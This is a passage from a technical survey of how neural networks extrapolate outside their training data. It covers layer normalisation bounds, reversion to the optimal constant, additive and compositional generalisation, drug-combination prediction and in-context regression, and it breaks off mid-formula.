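Activations of 1, 2 and 6 have mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, so normalisation turns them into −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. Activations of 100, 200 and 600 give the same result. A normalised list of $n$ activations has Euclidean length $\sqrt n$, however large the original activations are.

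For any fixed weights, layer normalisation keeps a network's output within a limit set by the size of those weights, even for inputs outside the training data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) used this limit in reinforcement learning from recorded data, where a network estimates the value of actions that may never occur in the recording. Overestimates for such actions can feed back into training and make it diverge, and the limit restricts how large they can be.

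This limit is only useful if the weights stay small, and fitting the data doesn't ensure that. As in linear regression, the weight on a feature that is zero on every training input can take any value. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that for some networks with layer normalisation, no single bound holds for all the weight settings that minimise the training loss. A guarantee therefore has to depend on how training selects the weights, and the paper's guarantee applies to gradient descent in the NTK regime.

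They first show that, without normalisation, there is a finite training set after which the output of an infinitely wide, fully connected network with ReLU or similar activations, averaged over random starting weights, has no upper limit. The kernel values $K(x,x_i)$ that make up the prediction grow with $x$, and they prove the result by constructing a training set for which this growth doesn't cancel.

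A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps $K(x,x)$ below a constant for every input. After training on any finite dataset whose kernel matrix is invertible, the average output also stays below a finite bound everywhere. The result extends to GELU and most other common activations. The bound rises with the number of training examples and the size of the largest answer, and it becomes very large if two training inputs are nearly identical, because the kernel matrix is then almost singular. The bound covers the worst case, so it may be far above any sensible answer.

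### Why the kernel stops growing

The reason is easiest to see when the normalisation follows the first linear layer. In a wide network with random weights, the first-layer activations on an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates have variance $\|x\|^2/d+b^2$, where $b$ sets the size of the random biases. Normalisation divides this variance out. All that the later layers can still detect about two inputs is the correlation between their activations,

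$$S(x,x')=\frac{x\cdot x'/d+b^2}{\sqrt{(\|x\|^2/d+b^2)\,(\|x'\|^2/d+b^2)}},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1.

The first-layer weights also contribute to the kernel. In a plain network, making the input ten times larger makes the output about ten times more sensitive to each of these weights. Here the normalisation divides by a standard deviation that is also about ten times larger, which cancels this increase. The whole kernel therefore depends only on $S$.

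With one input variable, $b=1$ and a training point at 1, $S$ is 0.774 at $x=10$, 0.714 at $x=100$, and tends to 0.707 as $x$ grows. The similarity to every training point settles in this way, so the prediction does too. As $x \to -\infty$, $S$ tends to −0.707, so the network can level off at a different value in that direction. By contrast, only the slope settles along a ray in a plain ReLU network.

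Saturating activations can produce plateaus without normalisation. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The target equals 9 at both ends of the training range, so a plateau needn't be close to the target's value at the edge of the data.

### Tests on curves, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on one-dimensional data from a sine, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalisation, the networks continued the trend at the edge of the data. With it, they levelled off soon after the edge. The result was similar whether the normalisation came before the first hidden layer, the last or all of them. Levelling off is wrong for the straight line, so layer normalisation worsens extrapolation on the one kind of target that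 plain ReLU networks extrapolate well. Ziomek and colleagues don't present it as a general solution.

The protein test had 45,730 examples, and the networks used nine physical and chemical measurements of each to predict a measure of structural deviation. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and took the OOD test on the larger ones. The scores below are $R^2$ values, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average of the test answers.

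| Model | Smaller proteins (ID) | Larger proteins (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The plain network made more extreme predictions on large proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area. But a bounded output can't be the whole explanation, because XGBoost's output is also bounded and it had the lowest score. XGBoost adds up decision trees, which give constant answers beyond their last split.

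In the second test, networks estimated people's ages from photographs. They trained on faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the OOD test used faces labelled "Others". A frozen image network supplied the features to the trained layers. The OOD $R^2$ was 0.47 with normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with normalisation before both the first and second layers, but the difference was within the margin of error. Normalisation before the second layer alone did worse, and no normalisation did worst, although all four versions did about equally well on the familiar groups. Human ages have an upper limit, so the task suits a network whose output levels off.

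### The optimal constant solution

The optimal constant solution is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i).$$

The optimal constant is the single output that minimises the training loss if the network ignores its input. For squared error, it is the average training answer. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. Some regression networks output a mean and a standard deviation, and train with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the predicted bell curve makes the correct answer less probable. Their optimal constant is the mean and standard deviation of all the training answers, which gives a much wider curve than the network would normally predict for one input.

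Kang, Setlur and colleagues proposed in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs tend towards this constant as the inputs become less like the training data. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with these three losses. The shifted data included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers.

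To measure how far each test set had shifted, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They then measured the distance between the network's outputs and the optimal constant. Across all three losses, the outputs were closer to the constant on test sets with higher OOD scores.

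The Gaussian networks predicted a larger standard deviation as the shift grew. This contradicts the simple explanation that unfamiliar inputs just shrink every output towards zero, which would make a classifier's probabilities more even.

The measurements have weaknesses, some of which Kang and colleagues point out. A test set made up of one common type of training image would get a high OOD score, even though the network handles it well. The distances are comparable only between test sets with similar answers. Kang and colleagues also kept only the OOD product reviews that the model had misclassified. Models often have low confidence on examples they misclassify, so this selection could by itself move the average output towards the constant. The image results don't have this problem.

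### How the signal fades

Each layer multiplies its input features by a weight matrix, and a trained matrix typically responds strongly to only a few directions. Features from training inputs lie largely along those directions. Kang and colleagues found that features from rotated digits and noisy photographs lay less along them, so multiplying by the weights produced smaller values. This reduction grew from layer to layer, until the bias terms largely determined the network's output.

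To see what the biases alone would produce, they set the input to one of the last layers to zero and ran the remaining layers. The output was close to the optimal constant for a classifier and for a network trained with squared error. Signals also faded in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with and without normalisation.

A theoretical analysis supports part of this account. In deep ReLU networks without biases, gradient descent tends to produce weight matrices that respond to nearly a single direction, more so as depth and width increase. If the features at any layer have little component along that direction, the network's output is small. If a bias is added at the end, training makes that bias proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore matches the optimal constant only if those examples have the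 same class balance as the whole dataset. For example, if 90% of the labels are +1 but the boundary examples are evenly split, the bias is zero.

The way networks learn early in training helps explain why the biases would store the average answer. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, show that networks learn the optimal constant before they learn to tell inputs apart. A bias strengthens the pattern that all examples share, and the linear networks they analyse learn stronger patterns sooner. Convolutional networks and human learners showed the same early phase. These results make the measurements by Kang and colleagues less surprising, though they don't prove that the constant remains in the biases at the end of training.

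The early phase can also occur without biases if the inputs have enough in common. In a linear network, the default answer is then proportional to the input's overlap with the average training input. For an input with no overlap, the default answer would disappear too, and the output would go to zero.

### Exceptions and later results

Networks don't revert to a default answer when an input strengthens their familiar features. Kang and colleagues tested a digit classifier on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to increase the classifier's error as much as possible. A separate, simple classifier could tell these images from the training images, but the digit classifier's features were larger than normal and its outputs were further from the optimal constant, the single output that would minimize training loss if the network ignored its input.

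Ordinary image noise caused another exception. A network's age estimates moved towards the constant on blurred faces, but moved upwards, away from it, on faces with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, so the noise looked like extreme old age.

Later theory reaches similar conclusions under strong assumptions. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) studies neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the features of each class gather around one point. It shows that, with weight decay, the features of an unfamiliar class move to the origin and the average output becomes uniform across classes. A uniform output equals the optimal constant only if the training classes are equally common.

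*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) considers transformers like TabPFN, which weight each example in a table by its relevance to the query. If a query is so unusual that no example gets more weight than another, the model averages them all, so it gives every such query the same prediction. The paper treats this as an idealisation defensible only for a single attention layer.

### Larger features and weaker features

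These findings are compatible with linear growth because they concern different kinds of shift. The theory by Kang and colleagues covers only inputs within a ball of radius one, which excludes distant points on a ray. Rocha and colleagues explain the differing results by the type of network. In their account, regression networks with few inputs and no normalisation diverge, while normalisation, softmax or many inputs favour a constant output. But blur and impulse noise had opposite effects on the same network, so the direction of the shift also matters.

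Suppose the last layer receives two features, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and outputs $5+2\phi_1$. In training, $\phi_1$ was 3 or −3 equally often and $\phi_2$ was always zero, so the outputs were 11 and −1, and the default is 5. A second layer applies the same formula after rescaling the feature vector to length 3, a simplified form of layer normalisation.

| Features | Change from $(3,0)$ | Plain output | Output with rescaling |
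|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,\,0)$ | None | 11 | 11 |
| $(30,\,0)$ | Familiar feature ten times larger | 65 | 11 |
| $(3,\,30)$ | Large unfamiliar feature added | 11 | 5.6 |
| $(0.3,\,3)$ | Familiar feature mostly replaced | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Enlarging the familiar feature makes the plain layer's output grow linearly, while the rescaled layer's output levels off. Replacing that feature with an unfamiliar one brings both outputs close to the default. Adding a large unfamiliar feature alongside the familiar one doesn't change the plain layer's output, but in the other layer, rescaling then shrinks the familiar feature, and the output falls back toward the default.

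Which column is better depends on the target. If the true answer keeps growing with $\phi_1$, the plain layer is right at $(30,0)$ and the rescaled one is off by 54. If $\phi_2$ is an irrelevant change of background, the correct answer at $(3,30)$ is still 11, and rescaling makes the prediction worse. If the true answer stops growing, or the new feature makes the old one uninformative, the rescaled layer is safer.

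Ziomek and colleagues give another reason why Kang's networks didn't diverge. When a ReLU network has very many inputs, its kernel is roughly constant until the input becomes large, and most of that constant region may lie outside the training data. So an image can be well outside the training data long before linear growth becomes noticeable.

### When the default is safe

A network that falls back to the average training answer makes an error equal to the distance between that average and the true answer. The error is small if the correct answers for unfamiliar inputs are close to the average, and large if those answers are as unusual as the inputs. When a network is trained with squared error, nothing in its output marks the answer as a default. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant prediction more dangerous in some respects than a diverging one, because it arouses less suspicion.

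A Gaussian network's default has a wide standard deviation, which warns the user that the prediction is uncertain. Whether a classifier's default gives a similar warning depends on the class balance in its training data. If 99% of the training scans were healthy, the default is "healthy" with 99% confidence, and a scan from an unfamiliar machine could get that answer because the network detected none of the features it had learned.

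The loss function determines the default, so a designer can choose a loss whose default is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this on selective classification, in which a model may abstain. A correct label earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of every action and then took the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, choosing any fixed class without seeing the image earns on average

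$$0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5,$$

so the default is to abstain. With other rewards, it might not be. If a wrong label cost less than 1/9, guessing would earn more than abstaining on average, and the same network would fall back to a guess.

An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy does not have abstaining as its default, because every training image has a correct class and abstaining is never the right answer. Its optimal constant output instead gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

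On four image datasets, the reward predictor, the classifier and an oracle earned similar rewards on the training distribution. As the shift grew, the reward predictor abstained more often and the classifier almost never did, so the reward predictor's advantage over the classifier grew. Its rewards stayed fairly close to those of the oracle, a classifier that used the shifted data to calibrate its probabilities and abstained whenever its confidence was too low. (With exact probabilities, answering has a positive expected reward only if $p-4(1-p)>0$, where $p$ is the probability of being correct, so the confidence must be above 80%.) The experiment shows that the loss controls what happens under a shift. It doesn't show that predicting rewards is better than using an ordinary classifier with an 80% threshold, because it didn't test that threshold without the oracle's calibration.

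For fine-tuned language models, the default comes from a narrower set of examples, the unfamiliar ones in the fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. Correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while the target answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge were half B and half C. On new questions beyond its knowledge, the model's predictions approached the same split between B and C.

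They also trained models to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and these models gave that reply more often the less familiar a new question was. In models trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, familiarity made no difference to how often they gave it. In reinforcement learning, the rewards similarly controlled how models handled unfamiliar questions. With rewards of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, models guessed on these questions if the reward for abstaining was also −3, and abstained if it was 0. On a question with four options, a random guess has an average reward of −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

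All these designs depend on the network falling back to its default, and the noisy-face example shows that it may not. *TrustMix* (2026) builds the fallback in by mixing the model's predicted distribution with a chosen default, which gets more weight as the input moves away from the training data. It measures distance relative to how much the data varied in each direction. Far enough away, the output is only the default. The default therefore also replaces the model's predictions in directions where they would have stayed correct. In a test by Rocha and colleagues, the exact rule learned from the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of distant queries, and distance-based measures gave those same queries the highest uncertainty.

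## When new combinations of familiar factors are safe

An input can lie outside the training support even though every part of it is familiar. For example, a medical model may have trained on many elderly patients and many patients taking a new drug, but no elderly patients taking that drug. A default answer for such a patient would ignore what the model has learned about each factor. Whether the model can do better than that depends mainly on whether the factors' effects are additive.

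### Filling in a missing cell

Suppose a farmer has measured the yield of a crop under three of four conditions.

| | No irrigation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 10 | 13 |
| Fertiliser | 14 | ? |

Fertiliser alone adds 4 to the baseline yield of 10, and irrigation alone adds 3. If the effects add, the missing yield is $10+4+3=17$, so the three known yields determine the fourth. If the factors interact, the missing yield could be anything. Irrigation might help the crop absorb the fertiliser and raise the yield to 25, or wash the fertiliser away and leave it at 13. We can't tell from the three measurements whether the factors interact, because an additive model fits any three numbers exactly.

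Whether effects add also depends on the scale. If fertiliser multiplies the yield by 1.4 and irrigation by 1.3, the fourth yield is 18.2. These effects interact on the original scale but are additive on a logarithmic one.

With more values per factor, an additive model needs only a small share of the cells. A table with 10 rows and 10 columns has 100 cells, but 19 of them can determine the other 81. Those 19 must be connected, meaning that we can get from any row to any other by stepping between observed cells that share a row or column. Suppose instead that the observed cells form two blocks with no row or column in common. Adding 5 to every row effect in one block and subtracting 5 from every column effect in that block changes no observed cell, but it shifts by 5 every prediction that combines a row from one block with a column from the other.

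### A guarantee for additive models

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a version of this for models of the form $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, where each $f_i$ can be any curve. They take two such functions, $f$ and $g$, and compare the average squared size of the difference $h=f-g$ on the test and training distributions. The worst case over all pairs is

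$$\tau=\sup_{h\neq 0}\;\frac{\mathbb E_Q[h^2]}{\mathbb E_P[h^2]}.$$

The mean squared error between the trained model and the true function on the test distribution is at most $\tau$ times the error on the training distribution.

For a table with two factors, they show that

$$\tau\le\frac{2}{\lambda_2}\,\max_{i,t}\frac{Q(x_i=t)}{P(x_i=t)}.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ measures how well the training cells are connected, and it is zero if they split into separate blocks. The maximum compares how often each factor value occurs in testing and in training. The density ratio here covers one factor at a time, unlike in importance weighting, so a combination can be new as long as each of its values appeared in training.

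Suppose the three observed cells in the farmer's table are equally common in training and the test always uses the missing cell. Then $\lambda_2=0.5$, the largest ratio is 3, and the bound is 12. The exact value of $\tau$ is 9. If the model is off by 0.1 in each observed cell and the signs are unfavourable, the errors add up to 0.3 in the missing cell, and the squared error there is nine times that in each observed cell.

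When few training examples link two blocks, test error can be much larger than training error. Suppose that only 1% of the training data link the blocks, and that the test consists entirely of combinations across them. If a model is exactly right within the blocks and off by the same amount on every combination across them, its mean squared error will be 100 times larger in the test than in training.

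For $d$ real-valued inputs, the theorem requires three conditions:

- Each input has the same distribution in training and in testing, although the inputs may be correlated differently.
- Every pair of inputs is jointly Gaussian.
- The training covariance matrix of the standardised inputs has a smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ above zero, so no input is an exact linear combination of the others.

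Then $\tau\le d/\lambda_{\min}$. For two inputs with correlation $\rho$, $\lambda_{\min}$ is $1-|\rho|$, so the bound is 4 for a correlation of 0.5 and 200 for a correlation of 0.99.

These numbers are close to those for linear models. If the test data reverse a positive correlation from $\rho$ to $-\rho$, the worst ratio for linear functions is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 3 and 199 in the same two cases. Allowing arbitrary curves instead of straight lines therefore makes the worst case almost no worse. The risk comes from the direction in which the two inputs differ, because highly correlated training data hardly vary along it.

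The Gaussian result doesn't cover shifts outside the training support, because a Gaussian distribution with correlation below 1 has positive density everywhere, although the density ratio has no upper limit. The result for tables does cover combinations with zero probability in training.

Dong and Ma also allow interactions within groups of inputs. If the inputs split into two groups and the target is $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now vectors, a similar bound holds for Gaussian data as long as the joint distribution within each group stays the same. Their proof doesn't extend to three or more groups.

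If the target is only approximately additive, the deviation from additivity can add up to $(8\tau+4)\,\epsilon$ to the test error, where $\epsilon$ is the squared error of an additive approximation, averaged equally over training and test inputs. Small interactions therefore add little error when $\tau$ is small. But $\epsilon$ can't be determined from the training data alone, because it depends partly on the test answers.

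### Networks without the additive structure

No such guarantee exists for unrestricted two-layer ReLU networks. Dong and Ma consider inputs of length one and a test point $t$ at some distance from all the training data. A single hidden unit is enough to cause trouble. The function

$$a\max(0,\;t\cdot x-0.99)$$

is zero unless $x$ lies within about 0.14 of $t$. If no training input is that close, adding this function to a network leaves its fit unchanged but moves the prediction at $t$ by $0.01a$, which can be as large as we like, so $\tau$ is infinite.

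This counterexample shows that the network can represent a bad solution, but training might still favour a better one. Dong and Ma tested this on simulated data where the target was additive and each group of inputs had the same distribution in training and testing. They compared a sum of two networks, one per group, with a single network that received both groups.

| Model | ID loss | OOD loss |
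|---|---|---|
| Sum of two networks | 0.00100 | 0.00118 |
| Single network | 0.00105 | 0.01235 |

The single network's loss grew about twelvefold. This network could represent everything that the sum could, and it fitted the training distribution almost equally well, so the difference came from the structure that Dong and Ma had imposed on the sum.

Some networks sum the separate contributions of familiar factors on new combinations, even though they weren't explicitly designed to. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse kernel models in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on which components they share. For a pair of components seen together in training, the output is $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$. For an unseen pair, the $f_{12}$ term is absent, leaving $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$. With three or more components,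 the model also adds terms for any smaller combinations that occurred in training, but it can't produce an interaction term for a combination that was absent from training.

Even when the target is additive, an output of additive form can be wrong, because $f_{12}$ may absorb part of the individual factors' effects during training. For example, one kernel gives two cells one unit of similarity for a shared row, one for a shared column, and one more if both match. Fitted exactly to the farmer's three yields, it predicts 8.7 for the missing cell. Without the extra unit, it predicts 17.

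### When distributions combine

When factors change a whole distribution, their effects may add on a less obvious scale. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) study models in which an attribute $a$, such as the drugs given to a cell, determines the distribution of a hidden concept $c$, such as the cell's state. The concept then produces the observation, such as a microscope image. Neither the concept nor the process that produces the observation is known in advance, and both can be highly nonlinear.

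Their central quantity is the attribute potential, the logarithm of a ratio between two densities:

$$\Delta_a(c)=\log p(c\mid a)-\log p(c\mid a_0),$$

where $a_0$ is a reference attribute, such as no drug. If the potentials of drugs A and B add, up to a constant that keeps the total probability at one, then

$$p(c\mid A,B)\;\propto\;\frac{p(c\mid A)\,p(c\mid B)}{p(c\mid a_0)}.$$

Suppose an untreated cell has a 50% chance of dividing, drug A raises this to 75%, and drug B raises it to 80%. The odds are 1, 3 and 4, so multiplying the two drugs' effects on the odds gives 12 for both drugs together, a probability of 92%. Adding the changes in probability would give 105%.

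The main extrapolation theorem generalises this. It assumes that each attribute $a$ has a fixed list of numbers $\varphi(a)$, and that every potential in the model class is linear in $\varphi(a)$, again up to a constant. If the list for a new attribute is a weighted sum of the lists for observed attributes, with weights that sum to one and may be negative, then any two models that agree on the observed attributes also agree on the new one.

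The list can include interactions, such as an entry that is 1 only when drugs A and B are both present. If there are ten drugs and no interactions among three or more, then 56 experiments, covering no drug, each single drug and each pair, determine the distribution for all 1,024 combinations. The potential for three drugs is the sum of the potentials for the three pairs minus the sum for the three single drugs.

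We sometimes have a causal reason to expect potentials to add. If a system consists of separate mechanisms and each intervention replaces a different one, the unchanged mechanisms cancel in the density ratio. The potential for several interventions together is then the sum of their separate potentials.

Without structure of this kind, Yi and colleagues point out, the observed attributes don't constrain an unseen one. Their theory also assumes that every attribute gives positive density to the same concept values, which excludes interventions that fix a variable at an exact value. The 56 experiments can't reveal an interaction among three drugs, so the theorem has to assume there isn't one.

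### Interactions from one factor at a time

If training varies only one factor at a time, the average outputs contain no information about how the factors interact, but the noise around those averages may. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses this noise in a method called DExtrI. The method extends engression, a model in which noise enters before the nonlinear function is applied, to several inputs.

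Suppose, for example, that the true rule is $Y=e^{x_1+x_2+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, and that in training at least one of the inputs is always zero. At $(0,0)$ the median answer is 1 and the 84th percentile, where $\varepsilon=1$, is 2.72. At $(1,0)$ the median is also 2.72, so raising $x_1$ by one has the same effect as raising the noise by one. The same is true of $x_2$. We can therefore predict the median at $(1,1)$ by reading off the 84th percentile at $(1,0)$, which is $e^2\approx7.39$, the correct answer. Adding the separate effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the median would have given $2.72+2.72-1=4.44$.

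This assumes the noise is inside the exponential. The same training data could come from an additive rule whose noise increases with either input, in which case 4.44 would be right.

The full model has the form

$$Y=\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k\cdot x+h_k(\varepsilon)\big),$$

where the first sum contains the separate effects and the second the interactions. Šola and colleagues prove that data from the axes determine the distribution of $Y$ for every combination of input values within the observed ranges, under conditions that include the following:

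- The interaction part always increases with $\varepsilon$, and the noise inside each interaction is unbounded in both directions.
- Each $g_k$ is a sum of exponentials, possibly multiplied by polynomials, but isn't itself a polynomial.
- Different interactions involve different sets of inputs, and the noise terms inside them grow at different rates.

Without the last condition, two models with different interactions can produce the same data on the axes. The theorem also excludes a simple product such as $x_1x_2$, because it doesn't allow polynomial interaction functions. The neural network that implements DExtrI doesn't enforce all these conditions.

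Šola and colleagues tested the method on two collections of cancer-drug experiments, training on single drugs and testing on combinations. The O'Neil collection had 11,856 training measurements on 38 drugs and 358,560 test measurements. The table gives mean squared errors, scaled so that 1 equals the variance of the training answers.

| Method | O'Neil | ALMANAC |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
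| Additive network | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Engression | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary network | 2.52 | 0.81 |

DExtrI had a clear advantage on O'Neil, but the additive network did best on ALMANAC, perhaps because interactions matter less there or don't have the assumed form. Errors are large on both datasets, even for the better model.

In a second test, the methods predicted the error rate of a machine-learning model from five of its settings. The training data contained 39 measurements, each with at most one setting changed from its middle value. DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, though it barely beat engression on one of them. On the eighth, its error was 3.38, compared with 1.83 for engression.

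Real samples seldom have all but one input exactly at baseline, so Šola and colleagues also took six datasets, trained on the samples with at most one input far from its baseline, and tested on the rest. DExtrI had the lowest average error in every comparison. With 10% of a gas-turbine dataset as training data, its error was 1.28, compared with 7.48 for an ordinary network and 47.0 for the additive network, which shows that imposing an additive structure can produce much larger errors than imposing none.

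### Held-out combinations in image models

Large image models turn each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that simpler models then use. The embedding of a red square might be the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) tested how closely embeddings fit this additive pattern in CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captioned images, and in DINO, which learned from images alone.

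They used three sets of synthetic or controlled images in which every combination of factors occurs. One set, dSprites, varies shape, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. For each factor, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings from 10% of all combinations and tested it on other combinations. They also measured how well a sum of one vector per factor reproduced the embeddings, using $R^2$ (1 is a perfect match). The vector for "red", for example, is the average embedding of all red images minus the average embedding of all images.

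The $R^2$ was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the trained models, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. So the embeddings are partly additive, but a large share of their variation is not additive. On all three image sets, models with a higher $R^2$ classified unseen combinations more accurately. This pattern held when Uselis and colleagues changed the share of combinations used for training.

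A correlation across models doesn't show that additivity causes the accuracy, since a better model might have more of both. Also, the combinations were new only to the linear classifiers. The image models had already been trained on other data, which may have included similar pictures. The experiment therefore shows that fixed features can support classifiers that carry over to new combinations, but not how an image model handles a combination that was missing from its own training.

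Uselis and colleagues also prove that additivity alone isn't enough when a classifier is trained in the usual way. They consider factors with two values each, and require classifiers to be right on every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learn from. Classifiers can meet these requirements only if the embeddings are additive and the directions for different factors are perpendicular. Training on one reference combination, plus one combination for each factor changed on its own, can then be enough. For ten factors, that is 11 of 1,024 combinations.

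A two-dimensional example shows why the angle matters. A red square is at $(0,0)$, a red circle at $(2,0)$ and a blue square at $(0,2)$. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the vertical line halfway between the squares and the circle. The unseen blue circle, at $(2,2)$, falls on the correct side. If changing red to blue adds $(-1.5,\,2)$ instead of $(0,2)$, the boundary stays the same, but the blue circle moves to $(0.5,\,2)$ and the classifier mislabels it as a square.

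In the trained image models, directions for different factors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular. In an untrained model it was 0.32. Training seems to make the directions closer to perpendicular, as required, but not fully so.

Some changes can't be combined by addition. Moving a digit right and moving it down may both be familiar, but adding the two resulting images and subtracting the original doesn't produce a digit moved diagonally. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) represent each movement by a matrix that acts on a network's internal features. Applying the matrix for "right" and then the one for "down" represents the diagonal move, and applying a matrix repeatedly represents longer moves.

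The training images were handwritten digits on a noisy background, shifted horizontally or vertically but not both. An ordinary network's accuracy fell quickly on unseen combinations of shifts, while networks with these operators stayed accurate on most of them. This held even when the network learned the matrix from examples, with only a weak constraint that applying it enough times should return to the start. At test time the network wasn't given the shift, so it tried the possible shifts and chose the one that best matched stored examples.

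The training required labels for the size of each shift, and the demonstration covers only simple digits. Dinh and Deny note that nobody has shown these methods to work out of distribution on large, complex datasets. It is also unclear which layer the operators should act on when a transformation is harder to express in pixels, such as rotating an object in depth.

### Checking additivity

The word "linear" has a specific meaning for additive models. Describe each of the farmer's conditions by two numbers, one for fertiliser and one for irrigation, each 0 or 1. The missing condition is then a linear combination of the observed ones,

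$$(1,1)=(1,0)+(0,1)-(0,0),$$

and an additive target combines in the same way. Extrapolation needs both facts. The new input must be a combination of things seen in training, and the target must be linear in the coordinates that describe the combination, apart from a constant.

The target needn't be linear in the original inputs. The toy function $3x_1+x_2^2$ is additive even though it curves along $x_2$. If the training data include $x_2=5$ only when $x_1$ is small, an additive model can still predict the output for $x_2=5$ and a large $x_1$ that appeared elsewhere in training. Additivity doesn't help the model predict the output at $x_2=5$ if $x_2$ never exceeded 1 in training.

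Part of the check can be done with the inputs alone. Every value that occurs in use should also occur in the training data, and the observed combinations should be well connected. For numerical inputs, a very small eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is a warning even if the target is exactly additive.

To check the target itself, we need complete two-by-two blocks, in which all four combinations have answers. The quantity

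$$y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00}$$

is zero on average if the effects add. Suppose the farmer measures the fourth condition after all and gets 18.2. The result is $18.2-14-13+10=1.2$. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 1, this quantity has a standard deviation of 2, so 1.2 could easily be noise. With 25 measurements of each condition, its standard deviation falls to 0.4, and an average of 1.2 would be good evidence of an interaction. It is worth repeating the calculation with logarithms, where the interaction in this example disappears.

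To test whether a trained model can handle new combinations, Uselis and colleagues held out whole combinations instead of random examples. A random split usually leaves other examples of the same combination in the training set, so a model can score well without combining factors in new ways. Uselis and colleagues also suggest using their $R^2$ as a diagnostic for embeddings, but computing it as they did requires images of the combinations being tested.

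Data that vary only one factor at a time contain no complete blocks, so the first few measurements of combinations are especially valuable. They should include the combinations that matter most in practice, because effects that add in one part of a table may interact in another. For example, two drugs may have additive effects at low doses but a toxic interaction at high ones.

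## Shifts to new tasks in in-context learning

A whole task can also be a new combination of familiar ones. Researchers study this most precisely with in-context linear regression, where they can shift the task and the inputs independently and choose the exact direction of each shift.

Each prompt lists pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$ with $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, followed by a query $x_q$, and the transformer has to predict $w\cdot x_q$. The task vector $w$ stays the same within a prompt but changes between prompts, so the transformer can't store it in its weights and has to learn a procedure for working it out from the examples.

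### What linear attention learns

Much of the theory concerns a single layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer. An attention layer compares the query with each earlier example and adds up the examples' answers, weighted by the results of the comparisons. Ordinary transformers turn these weights into probabilities with a softmax. Linear attention skips that step, so its prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_q^{\top}A\,x_i)\,y_i = x_q^{\top}A\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_ix_i^{\top}\Big)w,$$

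where training determines the matrix $A$. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the prompt is long, the average in brackets is close to the identity matrix, so the prediction is close to $x_q^{\top}Aw$.

Setting $A$ to the identity would then work for every task. But in a finite prompt the average is only roughly the identity, and the discrepancies add error in every direction that $A$ lets through. If the training tasks never use some direction, the model lowers its training error by ignoring it. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, use the matrix that minimises the training error. Along a direction in which the task vectors have variance $\lambda$, it multiplies by

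$$\frac{n\lambda}{(n+1)\lambda+M},$$

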